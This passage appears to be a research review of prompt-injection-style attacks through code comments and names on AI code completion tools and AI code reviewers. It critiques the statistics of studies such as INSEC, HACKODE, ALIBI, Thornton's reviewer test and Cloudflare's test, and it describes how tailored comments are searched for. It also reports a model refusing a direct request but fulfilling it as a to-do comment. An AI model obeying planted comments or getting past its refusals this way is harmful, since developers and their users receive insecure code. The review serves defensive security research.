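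Misleading names can confuse people too, but one small comparison suggests that they affect people less than models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gave models the same 20 output-prediction problems that 50 computer science undergraduates had attempted in an earlier study. The students got 38.7% correct with neutral names and 38.0% with misleading ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 64.2% to 51.8%, and the smaller SmolLM3-3B fell from 44.0% to 34.2%. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with neutral ones, but with so few participants that could easily be chance. The other five models scored below 25% throughout, too low to show much.

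### Newer models, and models that can run the code

Nearly all the models above date from 2025 or earlier, and those in CodeCrash from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated CodeCrash's test of false comments on the leading models of 2026. The closest thing is a test of names in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026). It gave every variable in the CRUXEval functions a random name that is common in large Python projects but probably unrelated to the function. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76.4%.

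GPT-5.2's score fell just as much when the researchers kept the original names and rearranged the code without changing what it did, so its drop with random names doesn't show that it depends heavily on names. New inputs to the original functions lowered its score by almost 20 points. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so the near-perfect score may partly reflect memorised answers, and any change to a question would then hurt. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a strong model can ignore irrelevant names, at least in short functions. However, random names are a milder test than misleading ones, and both companies have since released newer models.

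Models still struggle with longer programs even without misleading text. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), accuracy on final outputs in the strongest setting was 93.0% for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones. It fell below 66% for predictions of the program's internal state partway through. A confidently worded false comment could plausibly push a model towards the wrong answer when its own calculation is this unreliable, but no one has tested that on these programs.

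Coding agents can run code instead of working out its result themselves. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave some tasks both to models working alone and to agents that could use tools. In one set of tasks, the right edit depended on the result of a loop of up to 200 steps. Models without tools did worse as the loop grew, while the agents, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often ran the code and stayed close to perfect. The agents struggled when they had to move the logic shared by two classes into a common parent while keeping every difference, a task they could not easily hand over to a script. The researchers attributed part of that failure to agents relying too much on names. The researchers had planted no false names, but an attacker could use false names to exploit this habit.

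Most of the false comments in CodeCrash are about return values. The code beside them contradicts them, and an agent could quickly check them by running the function. An attacker would choose a claim that is harder to check, like the false comment in `read_upload` from the start of this report. Running that function on an ordinary file name wouldn't expose the comment, because it returns the right file whether or not any caller has checked the name. An attacker would also need the model to approve a flaw or write one. Predicting output involves no such decision, so even a large drop in accuracy on these tests doesn't tell us whether an attack would succeed.

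## Experiments on code completion with planted instructions

Code completion is a more direct test, because the model can write a flaw into someone's software. Munir and colleagues ran such a test in *Hidden in the Comments* and found that about 85% of the code the models wrote under attack was insecure, but the experiment's design makes that figure hard to interpret.

### Ten small models and 700 web functions

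The attack tasks were 700 small functions for Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Each function handled one kind of visitor request and was missing its central part. A comment, labeled as a to-do item, an instruction or a task, described a version of the missing code that would create one of ten common weaknesses, such as letting the visitor choose which files the server opens. For comparison, the same models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Each model gave one answer per task and always chose the most probable next token.

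The models came from the StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen, Granite and CodeLlama families. Depending on the model, 77.4–92.3% of the completions with planted comments contained a weakness of medium severity or worse, compared with 1.7–5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Model size made no visible difference. A 3-billion-parameter Granite model had the highest rate, and CodeLlama, the largest at 13 billion, had nearly the lowest. Instruction tuning made little difference to the averages, though it lowered the rate by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points in three pairs where the tuned model was derived from the base model.

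Five programs scored the completions:

- Bandit, a static analyser for Python
- an analyser that traces whether a visitor's input can reach a dangerous operation
- a list of suspicious text patterns
- a search for passwords and keys left in the code
- Phi-3, a small language model that judges what the code does

Each finding f has a severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). If F(x) is the set of all findings on a completion x, its score is

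S(x) = max sev(f), over all f in F(x),

and x counts as insecure when S(x) is at least 2. One complaint from one program is therefore enough. Because the text patterns might simply have matched the flaws that the comments asked for, Munir and colleagues also scored the completions without them. The rates fell to about 62–79% for eight of the models and 46–54% for the other two, still far above the ordinary tasks. They also read the completions to check that each did its task. Among the insecure ones, 86–91% had a weakness rated high or critical, and even the best of the programs they tried as a filter missed about a third.

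A smaller check placed the comment at the top, middle or bottom of the file. Two models completed 30 functions for each position, and 70–87% of the completions were insecure wherever the comment was. With so few functions, the check could have missed a moderate effect of position, but it suggests that a plainly worded instruction can work without being next to the gap the model fills.

### What the user had asked for

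The prompt instructed each model to complete the parts marked by instruction comments, remove those comments, and return only the final code. A model that followed the planted comment was therefore also following the user's instructions. The required format also left the model no room to warn the user about the feature it had written.

The situation is plausible, since a developer might ask an assistant to finish all the to-do items in a project without reading them first. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would act on a planted comment that the user's request didn't mention. Some of the comments also left little room for a secure answer. If a comment asks for a page that runs any operating-system command a visitor enters, a human contractor would either build something dangerous or ask whether the client meant it.

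The comparison is also uneven because every attack item passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security flaw. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations contained weaknesses, with no attacker involved. Some of their 700 functions would therefore probably have been insecure even with a harmless comment. They acknowledge this and warn that the ratio between their two conditions (17 to 49 times, depending on the model) reflects both the comment and the task.

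A paired design would separate the two. Each function would appear twice, once with a comment that asks for the feature neutrally and once with the planted version, and everything else would stay the same. Let b be the number of functions that come out insecure only with the planted comment, and c the number that come out insecure only with the neutral one. For n functions, the effect of the planted comment is

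(b − c) / n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 280 of 700 functions are insecure with either comment, 300 only with the planted comment and 20 only with the neutral one. The code is then insecure in 83% of cases with the planted comment and 43% with the neutral one, so the planted wording adds 40 percentage points. Comparing the planted comment with ordinary tasks, where 4% of the code is insecure, would have given an increase of 79 points.

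In such a test, the user's request should be only "finish this function", and the planted comment should be in a different file from the one the developer is editing. The scoring would have to check for the specific weakness requested in the comment, because a general detector may react to the surrounding code and flag both versions of a task. Munir and colleagues give this as one reason for not pairing their tasks. Their other reason is that they had written the ordinary tasks independently, so no matching versions existed.

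DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request but fulfilled it when it was written as a to-do comment. This is roughly a paired comparison, since only the form of the request changed.

The study establishes that small open-weight models will build an openly insecure feature when a comment describes it and the user has asked the model to carry out the comments. The attacker needs no clever wording and no knowledge of the model. The study did not test commercial models. The nearest recent evidence on them comes from Nakibly and Babo, who found that four of the five Claude and GPT-5.6 models they tested never obeyed the hidden instructions they had found on GitHub. But those were instructions to agents in discussion threads, and they were usually far more conspicuous than a to-do item.

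Munir and colleagues also left open how subtle a planted instruction can be and still work. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) gives a rough indication. Hostile context raised the share of insecure code from 3.5% to 37.4% across models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Direct instructions succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 17.5% for indirect cues. The two OpenAI models wrote no insecure code without the hostile context, but were more susceptible to it than the open-source models. Both are now several generations old. The figures also cover several kinds of hostile context, so they can't be read as rates for comments alone.

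### INSEC: a few tokens above the cursor

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ran the same tasks with and without a planted comment, including on commercial tools. Their attack, INSEC, inserts a short comment, usually five tokens long, on the line above where the model will write. The user's request doesn't mention the comment. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct normally suggested a database query that was safe from SQL injection. With the comment in place, it suggested code that put user input directly into the query.

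The comment is a tailored one, adjusted to the model under attack. The search for it begins with a pool of candidates, which come from five sources:

- random tokens
- a to-do item saying that the code has a vulnerability to fix
- an instruction to use the insecure function or avoid the secure one
- a false claim that earlier code has already cleaned the input
- whatever comment the model itself considers likely to precede insecure code

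The attacker tries each candidate on a few practice tasks and keeps the 20 that most often lead to insecure code. A program then randomly replaces some of their tokens, tests the new versions, and again keeps the best 20. The attack needs only the model's output, so it works on a commercial service whose internals are secret, and it costs less than $10 for each type of weakness.

Instructions about which function to use were the most productive starting point, and the to-do item was the least productive. Sometimes the starting point needed no improvement. On one task in Go, a plain instruction to use a short, outdated encryption key made CodeLlama-7B write insecure code every time. In another case, the search raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure code from 65% to 96% by keeping the name of an insecure function and replacing the other words with foreign characters meaningless to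 human readers. Most of the final comments are a similar mixture of words, code fragments, foreign characters and emoji.

Jenko and colleagues tested the finished comments on tasks that they hadn't used in the search. The tests covered 16 types of weakness in five programming languages, with four tasks for each and 100 completions per task. They scored the completions with CodeQL, a static analyser, using rules chosen for the specific weakness. They checked 50 samples by hand and found that 98% of the weaknesses CodeQL reported were real. This design avoids two problems in *Hidden in the Comments*, because it uses the same tasks in both conditions and scores completions for the weakness that the attacker wanted.

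The comments raised the rate of insecure code by around 50 percentage points on most of the tools. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate rose from 22% to 73%. Comments tailored to a different model also worked, though less well. Those developed on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate to 55% and 59%, respectively.

An attack like this would soon fail if the tool's suggestions became noticeably worse. Jenko and colleagues removed one line from each of several hundred working programs and asked the models to fill it in. They divided the share of correct answers with the comment by the share without it. The loss was below 22% for every model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot lost almost nothing. The larger StarCoder2 models lost less than the smaller ones. A capable model apparently ignores the comment when it is irrelevant to the task, but still acts on it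 when the code is security-sensitive.

INSEC's attacker has more power than someone who can only write to a source file. In the demonstration, a malicious editor plug-in alters the Copilot extension, which then adds the comment to every request without showing it to the user. Anyone who can install such a plug-in can already run commands on the developer's machine and may have easier ways to do damage. Jenko and colleagues mention other routes, such as intercepting requests in transit. An attacker who plants the comment in a file depends on the developer requesting a completion just below it, because the comment was less effective overall in the other positions tested.

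The experiments covered Copilot in June 2024 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct released before then. The results show that commercial tools of the time were vulnerable. It is unknown whether a few odd tokens would steer the models that run such tools now.

An older line of attack plants docstrings in a model's training data. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) put insecure code in these docstrings, and the trained model then suggested the same kind of code to developers whose own files contained nothing planted. The attacker has to get the docstrings into the data before the company trains the model, while INSEC and the other attacks in this section work on finished models.

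### HACKODE: a correct answer with a comment in it

Some coding assistants search for answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on these assistants called HACKODE. The attacker posts an answer with correct, safe code and adds a string of seemingly meaningless characters. An assistant that consults the answer then writes its own version with a small flaw, such as copying one item too many into a block of memory.

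Zeng and colleagues place the string in a code comment near the line that they want the model to get wrong, so the posted code still runs properly. On Mistral-7B, strings in comments succeeded in 80% of cases, and strings in variable names succeeded in 11%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules for names, which allow far fewer characters and so give the search fewer options. This comparison is weak evidence about readable names such as `checked_path`, which mislead by their meaning.

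Like INSEC, HACKODE tailors its comment to the model, but it needs the model's weights. It calculates how each token in the comment affects the probability of the flawed code, then swaps tokens accordingly until the flaw appears. It then varies the wording of the question, the assistant's instructions and the layout of the prompt, and keeps adjusting the comment until it works on three random combinations at once. The finished comments average 33 tokens, about 3% of the model's input. Zeng and colleagues infer from this that people wouldn't notice them, although readers might well notice a string of stray symbols in an otherwise tidy answer.

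They tested the attack with 35 real questions on four open-weight models and reported an average success rate of 84%. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the specific flaw chosen in advance, a much stricter test than the one in *Hidden in the Comments*. They then attacked a complete assistant, built on the open-source application ChatChat, that fetched the doctored answers from local web pages. They reported an average success rate of 76% there, with 82% for Mistral-7B and 70% for CodeLlama-7B.

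The 76% appears to leave out the questions on which the attack had already failed. The percentages match 23 successes out of 28 for Mistral and 23 out of 33 for CodeLlama, and 28 and 33 are exactly the numbers of questions on which the comments had worked in the earlier test. Out of all 35 questions, the rate is 66% for both models. The figures for new prompts seem to have the same basis:

| Model | Questions on which the comment worked, of 35 | Of those, worked on all five new prompts | Of those, worked in the assistant |
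|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27 | 33% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 39% | 82% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 33 | 45% | 70% |
| StarChat2-15B | 30 | 33% | not tested |

A rate of 66% is still high, and the user never asked the model to follow the comment. But the assistant ran the same models the comments were tailored to, and the doctored pages were available for it to find. A real attacker would have to guess the model and get the assistant to find the doctored answer. Zeng and colleagues left commercial models for future work, and all four models in the table are now old.

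### Flawed code left in comments

A planted comment can also influence a model by giving it an example to copy. Programmers often disable code by commenting it out, and many never delete it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects on GitHub, and 21% of the commented-out lines that they could analyse had defects.

Researchers took 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL had found a defect, cut out the defective lines and put them back as a comment near the gap. They then had GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools produced more defects than they did with no comment or with random commented-out code, and the defect rate reached up to 58%. Cutting the commented-out code in half didn't stop the effect, so the tools were evidently doing more than copying. Labelling the code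 as vulnerable had little effect, and telling the tools to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 22%.

An attacker could deliberately leave flawed code in a comment, although no one planted anything in this experiment. The comment would contain no instructions or claims and would look like the clutter found in most projects. The attack would probably work less well than the test suggests, because the commented-out code in the test was the original solution for the exact gap being filled, and an attacker would rarely know what a developer was about to write. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and many of the others concerned tidiness.

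### Models trained to write secure code

If planted comments work because models have never learned to prioritise security, then methods that teach them to should help. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tests three such methods. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input that pushes it towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model further on security examples. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo repair insecure code repeatedly until a static analyser reports no more problems.

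Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the tasks. In the inverted version, for example, advice to check the input became a note to skip the check. They first scored each method with its own original test, then ran all three on a shared set of Python tasks with unit tests that checked whether the code worked and whether it was safe. For the final score, they counted a completion only if it passed the unit tests, two static analysers and a check by GPT-4o.

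| Method | Rated secure in its own test, original → inverted comments | Passed the unit tests | Passed all checks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 93.7% → 80.6% | 5.8% → 1.3% | 7.0% → 9.3% |
| SafeCoder | 89.0% → 80.6% | 3.0% → 2.8% | 10.2% → 9.4% |
| PromSec | 88% → 95% | 13.3% → 3.1% | 15.5% → 17.6% |

The clearest result is that SVEN dropped by 13 points and SafeCoder by 8. These drops are modest next to INSEC's 50 points, but GPT-4o wrote these comments once, without tailoring them to the model. PromSec seemed to improve, though Tessa and colleagues suspect the scoring. PromSec's own test relies on a single static analyser, which code that doesn't work can easily satisfy. On the shared tasks, 60% of PromSec's output failed to run even before the attack, and 71% afterwards.

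The paper's summary says that under attack the share of code that is both secure and working collapses to 3–17%. That share was only 7–16% with the original comments, so most of the problem existed before the attack. The last two columns also contradict each other. Code that passes all the checks must pass the unit tests, so the combined rate can't exceed the unit-test rate, yet it does in every row. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither column is a safe basis for claims about the effect of the comments.

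Rewriting the comments as a student's informal questions lowered SVEN's rate by 9 points and SafeCoder's by 3. Beginners often write such comments, so these drops could occur without an attacker. With these comments, SafeCoder returned code for 46% of the requests on the shared tasks, down from 73%, so part of its lower combined score comes from missing answers.

SVEN also has a prefix designed to push the model towards insecure code. With that prefix, inverted comments raised the share of secure code from 35% to 46%. If the model were simply following the comments, its code should have become less secure, so the comments may work partly by disrupting the prefix's effect. Their content may also matter, because some explicitly described skipping the check as a serious security risk.

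## Experiments on AI code review with false safety claims

In a code review experiment, the model receives flawed code with a comment claiming the code is safe, and it can check the comment against the code. In a completion experiment, the model receives the comment first and writes code to suit it. In two review experiments from early 2026, comments written in advance rarely hid flaws from strong models. Later attacks with tailored comments hid nearly every flaw from some reviewers and almost none from others.

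### A hundred flawed samples

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short pieces of Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15–60 lines long, each with one known flaw. The flaws were of 91 types, including SQL injection, weak encryption and missing permission checks. Each piece came in up to eight versions, which ran identically and differed only in their comments:

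- no comments
- accurate comments that warned of the flaw
- neutral comments that didn't mention security
- misleading comments that described unsafe code as if it were the safe equivalent
- adversarial comments, which claimed that a security team had approved the code or that another system checked the input, and sometimes asked the reviewer not to report the flaw
- invented records of a security review, with named reviewers
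- long, accurate comments on harmless lines and a brief dismissal next to the flaw
- technical arguments that cited real standards in support of a false conclusion

Only the first 30 samples had the last three versions. Five commercial models reviewed all the versions under up to three review prompts, while three open-weight models reviewed only the bare code and the code with adversarial comments. The eight models ran 9,366 trials in total. The table gives the results for the ordinary review prompt.

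| Model | Flaws caught, no comments | Flaws caught, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
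| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The detection rate changed by −4 to +5 percentage points. Thornton's summary gives −5 to +4 because it reports the change in the share of flaws missed. Sonar Pro's figures cover only 75 samples.

To judge whether such changes could be chance, Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which looks only at the samples on which a model's verdict changed. For DeepSeek Chat there were six. With the adversarial comments it missed one flaw that it had caught in the bare code, and it caught five that it had missed. If the comments made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as one to five is

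p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14 / 64 ≈ 0.22,

where 1 and 6 are the numbers of ways to get no heads and one head in six tosses. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05. No other model came closer to it, and this change went against the attacker.

A test like this can miss a real effect. Thornton regards a loss of five points as the smallest that would matter in practice, but if a model newly missed five flaws and newly caught none, p would be 2/32, or about 0.06, which is not significant. Llama's verdicts changed on 23 samples, so to reach significance they would have had to split at least 17 to 6, a net loss of 11 points. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Over 773 pairs of reviews, they newly missed 48 flaws and newly caught 53. If the pairs were independent, an average loss of more than about two points would be unlikely, but they aren't quite, because the models were tested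 on the same 100 samples.

Truthful comments that pointed out the flaw also made little difference, raising the commercial models' detection rates by at most three percentage points. These models already caught about nine in ten flaws, which left little room for improvement, but they also seem to have relied mostly on the code rather than the comments. The clearest exception was a Java sample with a multi-step permission check, in which three models missed the flaw only when the adversarial comments were present.

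### The comments that seemed to backfire

The three most elaborate kinds of comment at first appeared to help the reviewers, with detection rates 2 to 11 points higher than for bare code. One possible explanation is that a comment full of security terms prompts the model to look for security problems.

The comparison was unfair, though, because Thornton had given the elaborate comments to the first 30 samples, which included no Java, the language in which the models caught the fewest flaws. On bare code, the commercial models caught an average of 98.0% of flaws in these 30 samples and 90.5% in the other 70. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.9% in the whole set and 100% in the first 30. With the invented review records it again caught 100%, which looks like a gain of eight points over the whole set but is no change on the same 30 samples. Thornton reported that the choice of samples accounted for nearly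 all of the effect.

The same 30 samples are also weak evidence that elaborate comments fail. If a model caught every flaw in the bare code, it would have had to miss at least six of the 30 once comments were added, a fall of 20 percentage points, for the test to give a significant result.

### What the samples leave out

One person wrote all the samples, and static analysers could find every flaw in them. Real projects have longer files and flaws that depend on several files. Thornton wrote the comments once and never adapted them to any model. The trials included no safe code, so they can't show whether the comments changed the rate of false alarms.

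The scoring may have favoured the models too. An answer counted as a detection if it contained any term from a list for that type of flaw. Some of the false comments name the flaw in order to deny it, so a model that repeated the denial and passed the code could be counted as detecting the flaw. This error can only occur when there are comments, because bare code contains no denial to repeat. That weakens Thornton's argument that such errors cancel out because both versions of a sample used the same list. A hand check of 74 answers included 14 responses to the elaborate comments, and one of those 14 was a false detection of this kind. That rate of 7% (margin of error 0 to 21%) would be enough to hide a loss of several points.

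### Cloudflare's malicious scripts

Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, tested whether false safety notices can mislead AI code reviewers. Customers can run small programs called Workers on its servers, and its researchers had found scripts containing notices to AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. For the test, they took 100 real scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, and a third relayed other people's internet traffic. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 safety notices at random points in each script and asked seven models whether it was malicious.

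Cloudflare doesn't name the models and calls three of them frontier and four non-frontier, meaning faster and cheaper. It reports 18,400 calls. That is more than the 16,100 that 100 scripts, 23 versions and seven models would need, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference. These are the shares of scripts that each model flagged:

| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
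| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

With 20 notices, five of the seven models held steady or flagged more scripts. With 1,000 notices, the average share flagged rose from 68% to 75%, probably because so many notices look suspicious. The language of the notices also affected some models' results. Non-frontier 3 flagged 68% of scripts with 1,000 English notices and 82% with 1,000 Russian ones.

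Cloudflare's test included no harmless scripts, so a model that treats any safety notice as a sign of malicious code would score well. The test also included no neutral comments, which would have separated the effect of the safety claims from the effect of extra text.

The attack clearly succeeded only against Non-frontier 1, which flagged a net 23 fewer scripts out of 100, a drop too large to be chance however the individual verdicts changed. But the drop seems to have come almost entirely from large files. This model could take in at most 376 KB of a script, and 46 of the 100 scripts were larger than 500 KB. With no notices it flagged 90 scripts, and since only 54 were smaller than 500 KB, at least 36 of the 90 must have been large. With 20 notices, the seven models together flagged 99% of the scripts under 100 KB and all of those from 100 to 500 KB, so this model can have missed at most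 about three of the 54 smaller scripts. It flagged 67 in total, so at most 16 of those were large. If Cloudflare's breakdown by file size covers all seven models, the model therefore flagged at least 20 fewer large scripts and at most about three fewer small ones. The notices worked on files that the model could read only in part, and the malicious lines may not have been in the part it read.

With 1,000 notices, two of the frontier models sometimes failed in a different way, returning garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. The effect of such a response depends on the program that calls the model. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to scan code, and found three that count an answer in the wrong format as "no vulnerability". Evron also found two that run a conventional static analyser and don't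 tell the user when code comments have silenced its warnings, so a planted comment can hide a warning without having to persuade a model.

### The drop to 53%

Cloudflare gives more prominence to its result for scripts in which the notices made up less than 1% of the file. The models flagged 53.3% of these scripts, compared with 67.3% of the originals. Cloudflare calls this range the bypass zone and concludes that a few subtle claims work better than many.

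The share of a file that the notices take up depends largely on the size of the file. A few notices can push a small script over 1%, while a script of several megabytes can hold many and stay under. The group below 1% therefore contains a disproportionate number of very large files, and the models rarely flagged those in the first place. Cloudflare's results by file size make it possible to check:

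| File size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives the average over the same 100 scripts each time. With no notices it is

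(36 × 94.1 + 18 × 100 + 3 × 70.8 + 10 × 70.0 + 33 × 17.6) / 100 = 66.8%.

The same calculation gives 65.1% with one notice and 66.9% with 20, so the 14-point drop disappears when the mix of file sizes is held constant.

A change in the mix of file sizes could produce the whole drop even if the notices had no effect. Suppose half the results in the group below 1% came from files over 3 MB, which the models flagged about 13% of the time, and the other half from small files, which they flagged 94% of the time. The average would be 53.5%. Cloudflare doesn't publish the actual mix, so this only shows that the explanation is possible. File size could also explain the near-perfect detection Cloudflare reports for files that are more than a quarter notices, since most of those files must have been small.

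The remaining drop is about five points, for files over 3 MB, and the loss by Non-frontier 1 more than accounts for it. File size had a far larger effect than the notices' claims, so an attacker would gain more from making a script larger than from adding a notice. The models flagged nearly every script under 500 KB and fewer than one in five over 3 MB. Many of the large scripts were mostly ordinary library code, with a few malicious lines somewhere in the middle.

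### Tailored comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that a fixed comment fooled four AI vulnerability detectors in 3–17% of cases, while comments tailored to the detector fooled them in over 90%. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, report that even meaningless strings in comments, names and other inactive parts of a program could hide at least 87% of the flaws that five of their six models normally caught, and 44% of those the sixth, GPT-5-mini, normally caught.

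Newer reviewers did much better against the same kind of attack. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) resubmitted 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects as pull requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which could run the code. The attacker had up to five attempts per vulnerability with comments in the style of *ALIBI*, and an attempt succeeded only if the reviewer approved code that a working exploit could still break. The comments succeeded in 2 of 159 cases (1.3%) against each reviewer.

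In one of these cases, the code served files over the web, and its faulty path check let visitors reach files outside the intended folder, much like `read_upload`. The code included a planted comment that the path was safe, but the reviewer still requested changes because the check was faulty. Attackers who could rewrite the code did better, succeeding 33 times against Sonnet 5 and 25 times against GPT-5.5, so these reviewers have weaknesses that the comments didn't exploit. The reviewers also weren't rejecting everything, since Sonnet 5 approved all 33 genuine fixes that Gong and colleagues showed it, although these fixed the same 33 vulnerabilities that had got past it in the rewriting attack.

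### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they count differently. Thornton's figures are net, so a newly caught flaw cancels a newly missed one. Wu and Nita-Rotaru take only the flaws that a detector caught without the comment and count how many it missed after the comment was added. Applied to Thornton's results, this measure shows that Claude Opus 4.6 missed 1 of 95 flaws (1%), Llama 12 of 72 (17%), and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 12 of 53 (23%). The range for all eight models is 1–23%, close to the 3–17% in *ALIBI*, so the two studies roughly agree on fixed comments.

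The net figure suits a company that wants to know whether false comments make its reviewer worse overall. Only the losses matter to an attacker who has one particular flaw to hide and can try a comment on the same reviewer beforehand. Some of those losses are probably random, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Thornton ran each case once and didn't repeat any bare-code reviews to see how often the verdict changed on identical code.

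Random changes help anyone who can try again. If a detector wrongly passed a flaw 15% of the time, and every attempt were independent, ten attempts would get it through with a probability of

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted their tailored attack as a success if any of up to 60 attempts worked, but gave their fixed comment only one attempt. They didn't test dozens of untailored comments, so it is unclear how much of the rise in success rate from 3–17% to over 90% comes from the tailoring and how much from the extra attempts. Extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent, because a model will catch some flaws every time.

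Another difference is whether a reviewer can identify the flaw without knowing if the comment is true. Some of Thornton's false comments describe things outside the file, such as a gateway that checks the input, but the flaws beside them were mostly recognisable from the code. For example, a database query that pastes in a visitor's text is bad practice whatever the gateway does. The main flaw in *ALIBI* was a missing check for an empty value, which is only a flaw if another part of the program can pass one in. A claim about that other part can therefore determine whether the reviewer reports the flaw. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute their success to claims of this kind, which the detectors accepted although nothing in the code supported them.

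The earlier example of the "validated upstream" comment shows how much this matters. Among honest programmers the comment was eight times as common on safe code as on flawed code, so a reviewer who takes it at face value should divide the odds of a flaw by eight:

odds(flaw | code and comment) = odds(flaw | code) × 1/8.

If the code alone makes a flaw 99% likely, the comment lowers the odds from 99:1 to about 12:1, and the flaw is still 93% likely. If the code alone makes a flaw 67% likely, the same comment lowers the odds from 2:1 to 1:4, and the likelihood falls to 20%, which reverses the verdict. The evidence from the code is weakest for subtle faults, which the models tested by Ulfat and colleagues often missed. The Java permission check that three of Thornton's models missed fits this pattern, though it is only one sample.

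Claims about a change's history or author are also hard to check from the code, and several studies found that they sway reviewers when they appear outside the source file. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) showed that misleading pull-request descriptions could get vulnerable changes approved. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato et al., 2026) found that claims of earlier approval were among those that most often got past two small models. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai et al., 2026), all eight models tested responded to cues such as the author's rank or an earlier verdict.

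The purpose of code can be just as hard to establish. *Bypassing Claude Code*, by Checkmarx, a company that sells code scanners, describes a function that ran a command giving an outsider control of the machine. Comments in the code presented it as a harmless cleaning step and a safe demonstration. Claude Code's security review reported no vulnerabilities. Checkmarx attributes this to the comments, but the review's explanation also mentioned that the files were in a test folder and that the package names ended in "-simulated". This was a single demonstration on an unnamed model, so it doesn't show how often reviews would fail this way.

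The age and size of the models also matter. The detectors in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open-weight models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. In the study of meaningless strings, GPT-5-mini was the newest model and by far the hardest to fool. Thornton's open-weight models stopped catching 14–23% of the flaws they had caught before, and the commercial ones stopped catching 1–7%. These results don't isolate the effect of the model. The reviewers that Gong and colleagues tested were newer, could run the code and faced only five attempts per flaw, and any of these differences could explain the fall from over 90% to 1.3%. The number of attempts probably isn't the whole explanation, because about ten were enough to fool each of the *ALIBI* detectors on more than half of the flaws. Separating the effects of model age and the ability to run code would require testing old and new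 models under the same conditions, which nobody seems to have done.

File size seems to have been decisive only in Cloudflare's experiment. Thornton's samples fitted on a screen or two, so the models could check every comment against all the code it described. A model that sees only part of a three-megabyte script has much less evidence to check a comment against, which is probably why Non-frontier 1 accepted the false safety claims there.

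### Compared with completion

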